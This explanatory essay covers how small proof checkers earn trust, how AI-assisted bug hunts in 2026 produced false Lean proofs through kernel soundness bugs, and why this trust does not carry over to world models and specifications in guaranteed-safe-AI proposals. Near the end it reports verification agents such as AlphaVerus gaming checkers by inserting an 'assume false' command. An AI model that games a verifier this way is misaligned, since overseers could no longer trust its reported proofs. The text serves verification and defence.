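# Why small trusted proof checkers do not extend to trusting world models and specifications

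## What does a small proof checker do, and why can it vouch for a proof nobody has read?

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal logic and accepts it only if every step follows one of the logic's rules. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that programs and chips meet their requirements. Checkers matter more now that AI systems write proofs, because a checker lets people accept a proof from an untrusted source, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

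Under some proposals for safe AI, an AI system may act only if it supplies a proof that it meets a safety requirement and a checker accepts that proof. Such a proof also needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of what could happen in the world as a result of the system's actions, and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do. Whether people can trust the model and the specification as they trust the checker depends on what makes the checker trustworthy.

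### Formal proofs, proof assistants and kernels

A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof in a mathematics journal leaves for a trained reader to supply. Its author writes it in an artificial language with a fixed grammar, and every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules. Modus ponens, for example, allows the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B". A program can check a use of this rule just by comparing strings of symbols, without understanding what A and B mean.

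N. G. de Bruijn's *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* traces the idea of checking mathematics by machine to Leibniz and Boole, who had no machines to do it. His own system, Automath, dates from 1968, and *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) calls it the pioneer of proof checking by computer. Automath had no automation, so its users had to supply every detail, which was slow. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that even with the better tools of 2005, formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week.

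People and AI systems write formal proofs with a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. The author gives high-level commands like "simplify" or "use induction on n", and routines called tactics expand these into low-level steps. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) calls the script of commands the proof document, and the full low-level construction in the rules of the logic the proof object. The kernel is the part of the assistant that accepts or rejects the low-level steps, without using the script.

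In Lean and Rocq a proof object is an expression, a little like a formula in a spreadsheet, and the kernel computes from it which statement it proves. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of the theorem that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The proof object is a recipe that takes any proof of A, applies the first premise to get a proof of B, then applies the second premise to get a proof of C. Working from the inside out, the kernel checks that the first premise applies to proofs of A and gives a proof of B, and that the second premise applies to proofs of B. It concludes that the recipe proves "A implies C" and compares this with the statement the author set out to prove. If the recipe used the premises in the wrong order, it would apply "B implies C" to a proof of A, and the kernel would reject it.

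This procedure does not depend on how the author found the proof. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text on a toy proof assistant, makes it a design rule that a proof session can succeed only if the checker accepts the complete proof object for the goal as originally stated. A poor search or a bug in the simplifier therefore cannot turn a false statement into a theorem, and can at worst produce an object that the checker rejects.

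### A refutation in two steps

An example from *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) shows the whole mechanism and is small enough to work through by hand. It concerns SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Engineers use them to find out, for example, whether any path of attack on a system exists. If the answer is yes, the solver can print the path for anyone to check, but a "no" comes with nothing to check. The solver is a large program, and Philipp's project caught several well-known solvers of this general kind wrongly reporting "no". The solver should therefore produce a certificate, which is evidence that lets others check the answer without trusting whoever produced it.

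The formula has two variables, x and y, each either true or false, and four clauses that must all hold:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment satisfies all four clauses. A table of the four possible combinations of values would show this, since each one violates a clause. But the table doubles in size with every added variable, and at 100 variables it has about 10³⁰ rows. The certificate instead has two steps, each of which adds a new clause and a hint listing the earlier clauses that justify it.

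Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. The checker assumes x is false and looks up clause 1, "x or y". Only y can now make that clause true, so the checker sets y to true. It then looks up clause 2, "x or not y". Both halves are now false, which is a contradiction. So x must be true if clauses 1 and 2 are, and the checker adds "x" to the list as clause 5.

Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4. An empty clause is an "or" with nothing in it, so no assignment can make it true. This time the checker has nothing to suppose, so it works from the clauses alone. Clause 5 makes x true. In clause 3, "not x" is then false, so y must be true. Both halves of clause 4 are then false, which is a contradiction, so the checker accepts the certificate.

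These five lookups are enough to rule out every assignment. If some assignment satisfied the original four clauses, it would also satisfy "x" by step 5 and the empty clause by step 6, but nothing can satisfy the empty clause. The same argument works for a certificate with ten million steps. Any assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses also satisfies the clause added by each accepted step, so a reader who understands the rule doesn't need to read the steps.

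The checker rejects a bad certificate at a specific step. If the hint for step 5 were 1, 3 instead, the checker would again suppose x false and get y true from clause 1. But clause 3, "not x or y", is then true, so the checker finds no contradiction and rejects the step, even though the clause "x" does follow from the formula. Philipp accepts this by design, because rejecting a correct certificate loses some coverage, while accepting a false claim would defeat the purpose of checking.

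The hints are there to keep the checker simple. An older certificate format, DRAT, lists the new clauses without hints, so the checker must search for the earlier clauses that produce each contradiction. The format in the example, LRAT, makes the solver's side record them. The certificate gets longer, and the checker gets small enough that people have proved its code correct. (LRAT also permits steps whose new clause does not strictly follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. That is still enough for the final verdict.)

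### The de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". Paulson quotes a definition of the criterion from a 2005 paper by Barendregt and Wiedijk. Many computer programs are faulty, so Barendregt and Wiedijk ask why anyone should believe one that says a proof is right. Their answer, which they credit to de Bruijn, is that the checking program only has to confirm that the proof follows a small number of logical rules. The program can be short even if the proof runs to megabytes.

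Paulson's quotation leaves out two sentences of the original that support part of the argument. According to the first, a mathematician or logician can inspect the small program in the usual way, so trust ultimately rests on a person reading code. According to the second, independent checking requires formal proofs of the statements. A doubter cannot recheck a proof that the system has discarded.

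The main rival design discarded proofs. In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner had a proof assistant at Stanford called LCF, short for Logic for Computable Functions, and its proofs kept filling the memory of a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor at Edinburgh, Milner kept only the theorems and dropped the steps. To make this safe, he used an abstract type, a feature of the programming language. The kernel defines a type called "theorem" and is the only code that can create values of that type. It provides the axioms as ready-made theorems and the rules as functions. For example, the modus ponens function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Tactics can call these functions in any order, but they cannot build a theorem any other way because the language's type checker rejects any program that tries.

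Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants follow the LCF design. The search for a proof stays outside the trusted code, as it does in systems that produce proof objects. If a system outputs a proof object as a file, a sceptic can write a checker from scratch and run it on that file. An LCF system normally supplies no such file, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel.

Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, thinks proof objects are too bulky to be worth keeping. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) he compares storing them to towing a spare car, and says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an unsound proof that an assistant's kernel had accepted. He also argues that assistants with proof objects tend to have bigger kernels. These assistants build features such as recursive data types into the logic, where a mistake can make the system inconsistent, while Isabelle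 derives the same features from a few axioms outside the kernel.

Kernel size is a fair concern, but it counts against particular logics more than against certificates. A certificate is still more practical when the proof comes from a stranger, because the receiver needs only the proof object and a checker of their choice. The receiver of an LCF proof must rerun the sender's script inside a full copy of the assistant. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that the standing advice among Lean's developers is to export the proof and run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that the checkers do not share a bug.

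### Why checking is easier than finding

Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that provability is undecidable, but whether something is a proof of a given statement is decidable. This means no program can determine for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, but a program can always determine whether a candidate proof of a statement is correct. A program searching for a proof has to choose among endless possible next steps, most of them useless, and may never find a proof. A checker has no such choices to make. It compares each step with the few earlier results that the step depends on, so its running time grows roughly with the length of the proof.

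In 2003, Appel and colleagues used their checker to type-check a proof of 287,285 lines in 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz Pentium III, or about 30,000 lines a second.

The largest recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of it in Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file, which would fill some 30 million pages. The independent checker nanoda accepted the file in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

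The rule about length has exceptions, because some steps are short to write but long to carry out. Suppose a proof depends on a program returning "true" for a certain input. Writing out every operation of the run as a logical step makes the proof about as long as the run. Alternatively, the kernel can run the program itself. Many type-theoretic assistants allow this under what Barendregt and Wiedijk call the Poincaré Principle, which says that certain equations need no proof if an algorithm can check them. The proof then contains one short line, but the kernel may take an hour to check it. The proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map, depends on computations of this sort, covering 633 configurations and millions of cases.

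Sutherland ran into this problem with a third checker, lean4lean. It went through the 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof one at a time and stopped on five because each contained a computation that exceeded its default step limit. All five passed once he raised the limit. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that building computation into the rules strains the de Bruijn criterion, since the checker must then contain a small programming language. They think this is acceptable because the basic steps of a universal computing language are very simple.

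### How small the checkers are

In 2003, Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest useful checker they could for proof-carrying code, in which a stranger sends a program along with a proof that it is safe to run. The whole trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold and that nothing else checks, was 2,668 lines. Of these, 803 were the C program. More than half of the C program read the input format, and only 167 lines checked proofs. Java virtual machines of the time, which gave computers similar protection from foreign code, had between 50,000 and 200,000 lines.

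Proof authors like to leave out details that a program can work out, but the code to restore those details would have added about 5,000 lines to the trusted base. Appel and colleagues instead made the sender spell everything out, which made the proofs larger. The hints in the four-clause example likewise lengthen the proof to keep the checker simple.

Checkers for today's logics are larger. In *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, put the checker nanoda at under 5,000 lines. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he asks for a kernel of "a few thousand lines" that people can audit completely. Lean's official kernel may not be that small. In a 2025 thread in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed that it was about 20,000 lines, adding that it wasn't designed to be minimal and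 had no sharp boundary. Even so, a checker is small enough that many people have written their own. The Lean Kernel Arena, which compares Lean checkers, includes ones in C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and x86-64 assembly, and Breitner counted 36 in December 2026.

### What the reader of a checked proof still trusts

A checker shows that a statement follows from the axioms and rules of its logic, so the logic has to be sound. Appel and colleagues show that a single added axiom can make a logic unsound. If the axiom counts as a proof of any formula, "false" becomes a theorem. For this reason, Sutherland's first checks on the Riemann proof included listing its axioms, and he found only Lean's three standard ones.

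Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when a slight extension of ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is consistent. The extension adds infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) go further in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* and prove that a formula of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in the extended set theory. Someone who already trusts that set theory therefore takes on no new mathematical risk by trusting Lean's rules, at least for such formulas.

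The checker's code can also contain mistakes, and AI agents found some in Lean's kernel in 2026. The compiler that turns this code into machine instructions could be faulty too, or an adversary could have written it to insert a back door into the checker. Appel and colleagues point out that their checker compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read. Another remedy is to build the checker with several unrelated compilers and compare the verdicts.

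A proof that the checker is correct does not remove this worry. Con-leche comes with such a proof, but de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that its guarantee still depends on the set theory the proof assumes and on Lean's compiler and runtime. His colleague Breitner made a second version in the programming language Rust because the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

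The checker depends on the hardware as well as the compiler. Philipp's list of what his system trusts leaves out attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the build machine. Chips do make arithmetic errors, as Intel's Pentium did with certain divisions in 1994, but repeating the check on a different kind of processor takes little effort.

The last item is the reader's own understanding of the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output, it recommends a tool called comparator. The tool takes the statement from the person who wants the proof and confirms that the submitted proof is of that statement, so the prover cannot substitute an easier one. For the Riemann hypothesis, this greatly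 reduces the reading. The formal statement takes two lines and says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known exceptions, has real part 1/2. But a reader also has to trust the definitions those lines use, and the definitions behind them.

Of the 2,668 trusted lines in the checker of Appel and colleagues, 1,865 state the logic and the theorem, and most of those describe the Sparc processor, instruction by instruction. The description of the "add" instruction, for example, specifies that one register receives the sum of two others and that everything else stays the same. If the processor description were wrong, the checker would still accept proofs based on it, but they might not hold for a real Sparc. Appel and colleagues suggest testing the description by deriving a simulator from it and comparing the simulator's runs with those of a real Sparc. That test would be an experiment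 on a physical chip and would not involve the proof checker.

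## How well have proof checkers held up since AI began writing proofs?

Before 2026, proof checkers gave users little cause for worry. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on the checker of that name, records that nobody reported a soundness bug (a mistake that lets a checker accept a false statement) in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, in its entire release history. Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls very few such bugs before 2026. Then AI models became very good at finding bugs and began to write more and larger proofs. Some users wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of writing the proof they wanted.

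### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

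*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the two unrelated bugs that the "disproof" relied on. The bug in Lean's kernel concerned data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a family tree in which each person has a list of further family trees. When the kernel translated such a definition into a simpler one, it dropped some arguments that the definition never used. It therefore never checked those arguments, so they could contain ill-formed expressions. Lean's logic forbids such expressions, so the mistake was in the program rather than the logic.

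Nanoda did check those arguments, but it had its own bug. When an expression picked one field out of a record, nanoda did not confirm the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and a fix appeared a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's proof had an expression in the spot that Lean's kernel never inspected, and the unpatched nanoda accepted it.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of "false", a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. The Lean team wrote a fix within an hour and released a new version the same day. Lean's release notes (2026) warn that the bug also got past comparator, the tool that checks that a submitted proof matches the requested statement, and urge anyone who handles untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

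De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each of two programs. Such checking protects well against accidents, since two unrelated bugs will rarely let the same false proof through, but it is weaker against a prover that can deliberately exploit both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. Breitner hypothesizes that both bugs were found in the same weeks because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

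In normal use, Lean's front end checks a definition before passing it to the kernel, and it would have caught the bad expression. The exploit used a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel, so some users proposed restricting such programs. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker can bypass the front end in other ways, for example by writing the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

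### The search for more bugs

The Collatz bug was the second in a week. On 22 July the Lean team had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes on that fix (2026), the danger was limited because an attacker needed a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

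Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and his first results led to six fixes. According to Lean's release notes for August 2026, three repaired soundness bugs, a fourth repaired a possible one, and the other two involved no known soundness problem. Only one of the bugs could get past comparator, and nanoda caught them all. This is evidence against Paulson's doubts about the value of independent checkers. However, Selsam was looking for bugs, and nobody had relied on the false proofs.

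Later in August, Selsam reported three more routes to a proof of "false", this time using OpenAI's internal models. Lean's release notes for September (2026) describe all three:

- To save time, the kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal, and it chained the results: if A equals B and B equals C, it took A to equal C without a new check. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so the kernel's answer to a question came to depend on which questions it had answered before. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this. Nanoda caught both.
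- A routine that decides whether an expression is a proposition answered "no" when it could not tell. It should have rejected the expression. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too, but the Lean team believes that lean4lean does not have this bug.
- The third bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a crafted input could make the counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime had no such problem.

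All three needed a deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to a team checking its own honest work. They matter more when the proofs come from strangers or AI systems.

The bugs suggest that the checkers are only partly independent. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author had ported that part from the official kernel, and nanoda had the bug in the proposition test. People who write a new checker for an existing logic often follow the original and can copy its mistakes. As far as the Lean team knows, however, neither bug was in all three programs.

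AI-assisted review found problems outside the kernel as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying the blue check marks of a finished proof next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Trail of Bits, a security company, came across the flaw in a function that extracts substrings while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed a memory error in the function and a mismatch between its logical definition and the code that ran.

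Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, as Paulson acknowledges when writing about the Collatz affair.

### A checker with a proof of its own

Breitner thought the real fix was a verified checker, one with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean. It did not yet cover the part with the Collatz bug, and de Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the mistake.

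On 30 July Breitner tried a shortcut, asking Anthropic's model Claude to write a checker that would justify each of its steps, as it ran, in a simpler logic based on set theory. After a few weeks the checker could process a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the bookkeeping made it too slow and he abandoned it. The project did produce a tool that rebuilds Lean's data types from a handful of basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions behave correctly. This tool later caught both exploits that the OpenAI agent had built.

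Its successor, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers the whole program, so it does not have to justify anything while it runs. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. As de Moura explains, the proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement to a member of that set. "False" corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of "false". This rules out the whole class of programming mistakes that Selsam and others had been finding in kernels. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer machine instructions than the official kernel.

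The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The proof also relies on Lean's official kernel to check it, and bugs in that kernel had prompted the work.

This circularity is less serious than it sounds because the kernel's known bugs produce false theorems only from inputs designed to exploit them, so a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger one. However, an AI system wrote this proof, and Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious. Anyone who wants more assurance can also check the proof with a separately developed kernel.

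Breitner made a Rust version of con-leche, called con-ron, to guard against compiler bugs. He had an AI system translate the code, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm.

Since October 2026, Lean has included a command, "lake check", that exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. With the option "--paranoid", it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Another copy of the official kernel runs with protected memory, so that a memory error like the counter overflow stops the check instead of silently changing the answer.

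### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Five weeks after de Moura announced con-leche, Alpöge released the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The statement applies four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Xena proposed the tests after OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to the post, AI-written Lean code provides real evidence only once someone has run such tests, and in many cases nobody had run them systematically.

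The Riemann proof passed all four checks. It used the formal statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof file. Two separate tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in the file was Mathlib's statement. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside authors accepted the proof.

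Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent from the same model family that had found the proof. Rubinstein published the scripts, so anyone can rerun them instead of relying on the agent's report.

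The certification came before any person had a readable version of the whole argument. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of AI, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

### Checking the solvers

Lean's developers repaired one proof assistant, while Philipp worked on a wider set of tools in November 2026 with what he calls a verification farm. There, AI agents write all the code and proofs, and a person reviews only the specifications. The farm accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts the certificate for it. Most certificate formats have two such checkers, a slow one that Isabelle generates from its own definitions and a fast one in Rust.

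Philipp's agents verified the fast checkers with Verus, which turns questions about a Rust program into logical queries and sends them to the solver z3. Trusting the checkers would therefore have required trusting z3, which the farm was meant to make unnecessary. So the agents extended z3 to write a certificate for each answer, and the farm's own checkers check these certificates.

The farm certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate verified process handled the other 16, which concern individual bits. But three of the packages were the farm's own checkers, and the rest were small examples by Philipp and his agents. He therefore does not claim the same coverage for other people's code.

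The farm also handles answer-set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of facts that fit a list of rules, for instance to find attacks on a security protocol. Both checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of the 15,693 answer-set runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

Comparing other tools with the verified checkers exposed soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the proof checkers, lrat-check, could accept the final step of a refutation even if its hints led to no contradiction, or if it had no hints at all. In the four-clause example, this would mean accepting the empty clause without looking anything up. Another, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it mistook variable 10 for variable 8 and found a contradiction that did not exist.

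The solver Sundance ignored commands to withdraw an assumption, so it could refute a problem using an assumption the user had already withdrawn. Philipp's verified checker accepts Sundance's proof because it correctly refutes a problem, though not the one the user posed. His other checkers avoid this error by reading the original problem directly.

Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November. Within three days, the maintainers of the solver clasp had fixed both defects reported to them, and the z3 maintainers had closed all three of their reports, two with fixes.

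Philipp also attacked his own farm with planted defects. The verified checkers rejected every forged certificate, but the ordinary software around them had six gaps. In the most serious, an altered checker passed every test but could still print "verified" for a proof it had rejected, because no proof covered the few lines that print the verdict. An earlier review had found that two programs read the same specially written symbol differently, so the farm certified a false result. Both times the agents' own tests had passed. Philipp closed the gaps but warns that his repairs may not stop new variants of the attacks he tried.

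### The strain of scale

AI systems now produce formal proofs faster than the tools for rechecking them can comfortably handle. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work and came to about 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines, which AI wrote in 11 days. Mathlib, written by more than 700 contributors, has 2.5 million lines.

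De Moura mentions one project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He says the current way of using external kernels to check proofs independently does not scale to projects this large. An external kernel needs the complete proof as an exported file, so even a small change to the project means exporting and checking all of it again. His team is working on more compact files and on kernels that recheck only what has changed.

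### Do AI agents exploit such bugs unasked?

In December 2026 Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. This is one developer's experience, but he works where people would probably notice such an attempt.

Agents do take shortcuts that are easier than finding a bug in the verifier. Philipp cites earlier work on AlphaVerus, a system for generating verified code, whose model learned to insert a command that tells the verifier to assume "false". Everything follows from "false", so the verifier then accepts any program. In another such system, AutoVerus, filters rejected 12% of the proposed proofs as unsafe. These agents used a documented feature of the verifier. Comparator and the lists of axioms exist to catch the equivalent tricks in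 Lean. If such filters block these shortcuts, an agent whose only goal is to pass the check has more reason to look for bugs in the kernel, so Breitner's observation may not hold for future agents.

### Why the repairs worked

The developers could fix these bugs quickly because Lean's rules are written down. Once Gopinathan isolated the unchecked expression, nobody needed to debate whether the kernel should have accepted it.

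A proof of "false" shows beyond dispute that a proof checker has a soundness bug. A surprising theorem, such as the "disproof" of Collatz, is less conclusive because it might conceivably have been true. People and AI systems hunting for bugs can therefore search for a proof of "false", and a program can tell when they have found one. The absence of such a proof is weaker evidence that the checker is sound, since a bug can remain in a kernel for years before anyone thinks of a way to exploit it.

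Finally, different kernels can check the same proof, and according to slides from Lean (2026), a disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. The developers can then consult the rules to see which kernel is wrong, fix it, and add the proof to the tests that every future kernel must pass. They can also run the corrected kernel on every proof that the faulty one accepted, if someone has kept the files.

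## What else must be trusted when a proof says an AI system is safe?

If several proof-checking kernels accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a reader understood the statement, little doubt would remain, because the hypothesis is about numbers. A theorem about an AI system that runs a power grid is also about the grid, so trusting the result requires trusting the theorem's description of the grid. Some researchers still want to base AI safety on checked proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

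### A short verifier for a powerful AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, start from the premise that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People can therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that it meets its requirements, as long as the AI does not also write the proof checker. People need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the program or the proof. The checker can be a few hundred lines long. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for Metamath, a very simple proof language, that is 300 lines of Python.

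The proposal would extend proof checking from software to machines. Graphics chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would contain secure hardware that blocks them from operating without a valid proof. If terrorists wanted an AI to design and spread a virus, the design software, the chips running it, the synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety.

Building such a system involves four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and expect AI to do the rest. They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so the finished programs would generally be ordinary code. Other AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it in that form.

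Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee control of a superhuman AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find.

A "model" in Gödel's completeness theorem is any structure that satisfies the axioms. A property that can't be proved from the axioms fails in at least one model, though not necessarily in the real world. If it can be proved, it holds in every model, but that includes the real world only if the real world satisfies the axioms. The axioms for a program on an idealised processor describe the instruction set, while those for a power grid also have to describe power lines, weather and people.

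Tegmark and Omohundro's open problems include bounding the error from treating a physical device as a computation, and building sensors with provably valid readings. They would also start with requirements that are easy to write down, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But their short list of what people need to understand leaves out the description of the world.

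### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, make that description a separate part of the design. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a specification and a verifier produce together. The definition sets a condition for each part:

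- The specification expresses the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a formal proof or a bound on a probability, for example.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it is an overapproximation, which means that it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more.

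Overapproximation allows a model to include people without predicting what they will do. The model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
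| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges rely on intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
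| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic, with neural networks tying some of its terms to the world | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
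| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can bring to zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the verifier's code, not the proof.

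World models and specifications have no equivalent of the small trusted proof checker. Trust in a level 3 world model depends on experts reading all of it. Level 4 involves a proof, but only that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that those laws alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe. A system can also combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it, and a guarantee that depends on both is no more reliable than the looser model.

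Separating the three parts requires the developer to write the assumptions down, so a regulator or the public can challenge them, as regulators already do in other safety-critical industries. It also lets parties that distrust each other check the same certificate against a specification they have all read.

### Three ways to come to harm

The guarantee is conditional. The verifier establishes that, in every world model in a given set, the system's probability of violating the specification does not exceed a small fixed number.

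People want to know the probability of harm in the real world. There are three ways for harm to happen:

1. The real world matches a model in M, and the system violates S. The proof limits the probability of this to e.
2. The real world matches no model in M. Call the probability of this m.
3. The system causes harm that S does not count as a violation. Call the probability of this h.

Every harmful outcome falls under at least one of these cases. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

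P(harm) ≤ e + m + h.

This holds even if the three cases are related to one another.

For the power grid, suppose S requires the frequency to stay within certain limits, and M allows for any two lines failing at once. If a storm brings down three lines, the real world is outside M and the proof no longer applies. Or the controller might satisfy S by cutting off a district with a hospital in it to keep the frequency steady, and people may die. In both cases, the checker would have correctly accepted the proof.

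Suppose that e is one in a million, and that careful people put m at 1% and h at 2%. The bound on harm is then 3.0001%. A stronger proof that lowers e to one in a trillion would reduce the bound to 3.0000000001%, a drop of about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Halving m, the doubt about the world model, would reduce the bound by about 5,000 times as much.

The proof may still be well worth having. If the controller would otherwise violate S in one case out of ten, the proof lowers the bound from 13% to about 3%. Better proofs would hardly lower it further.

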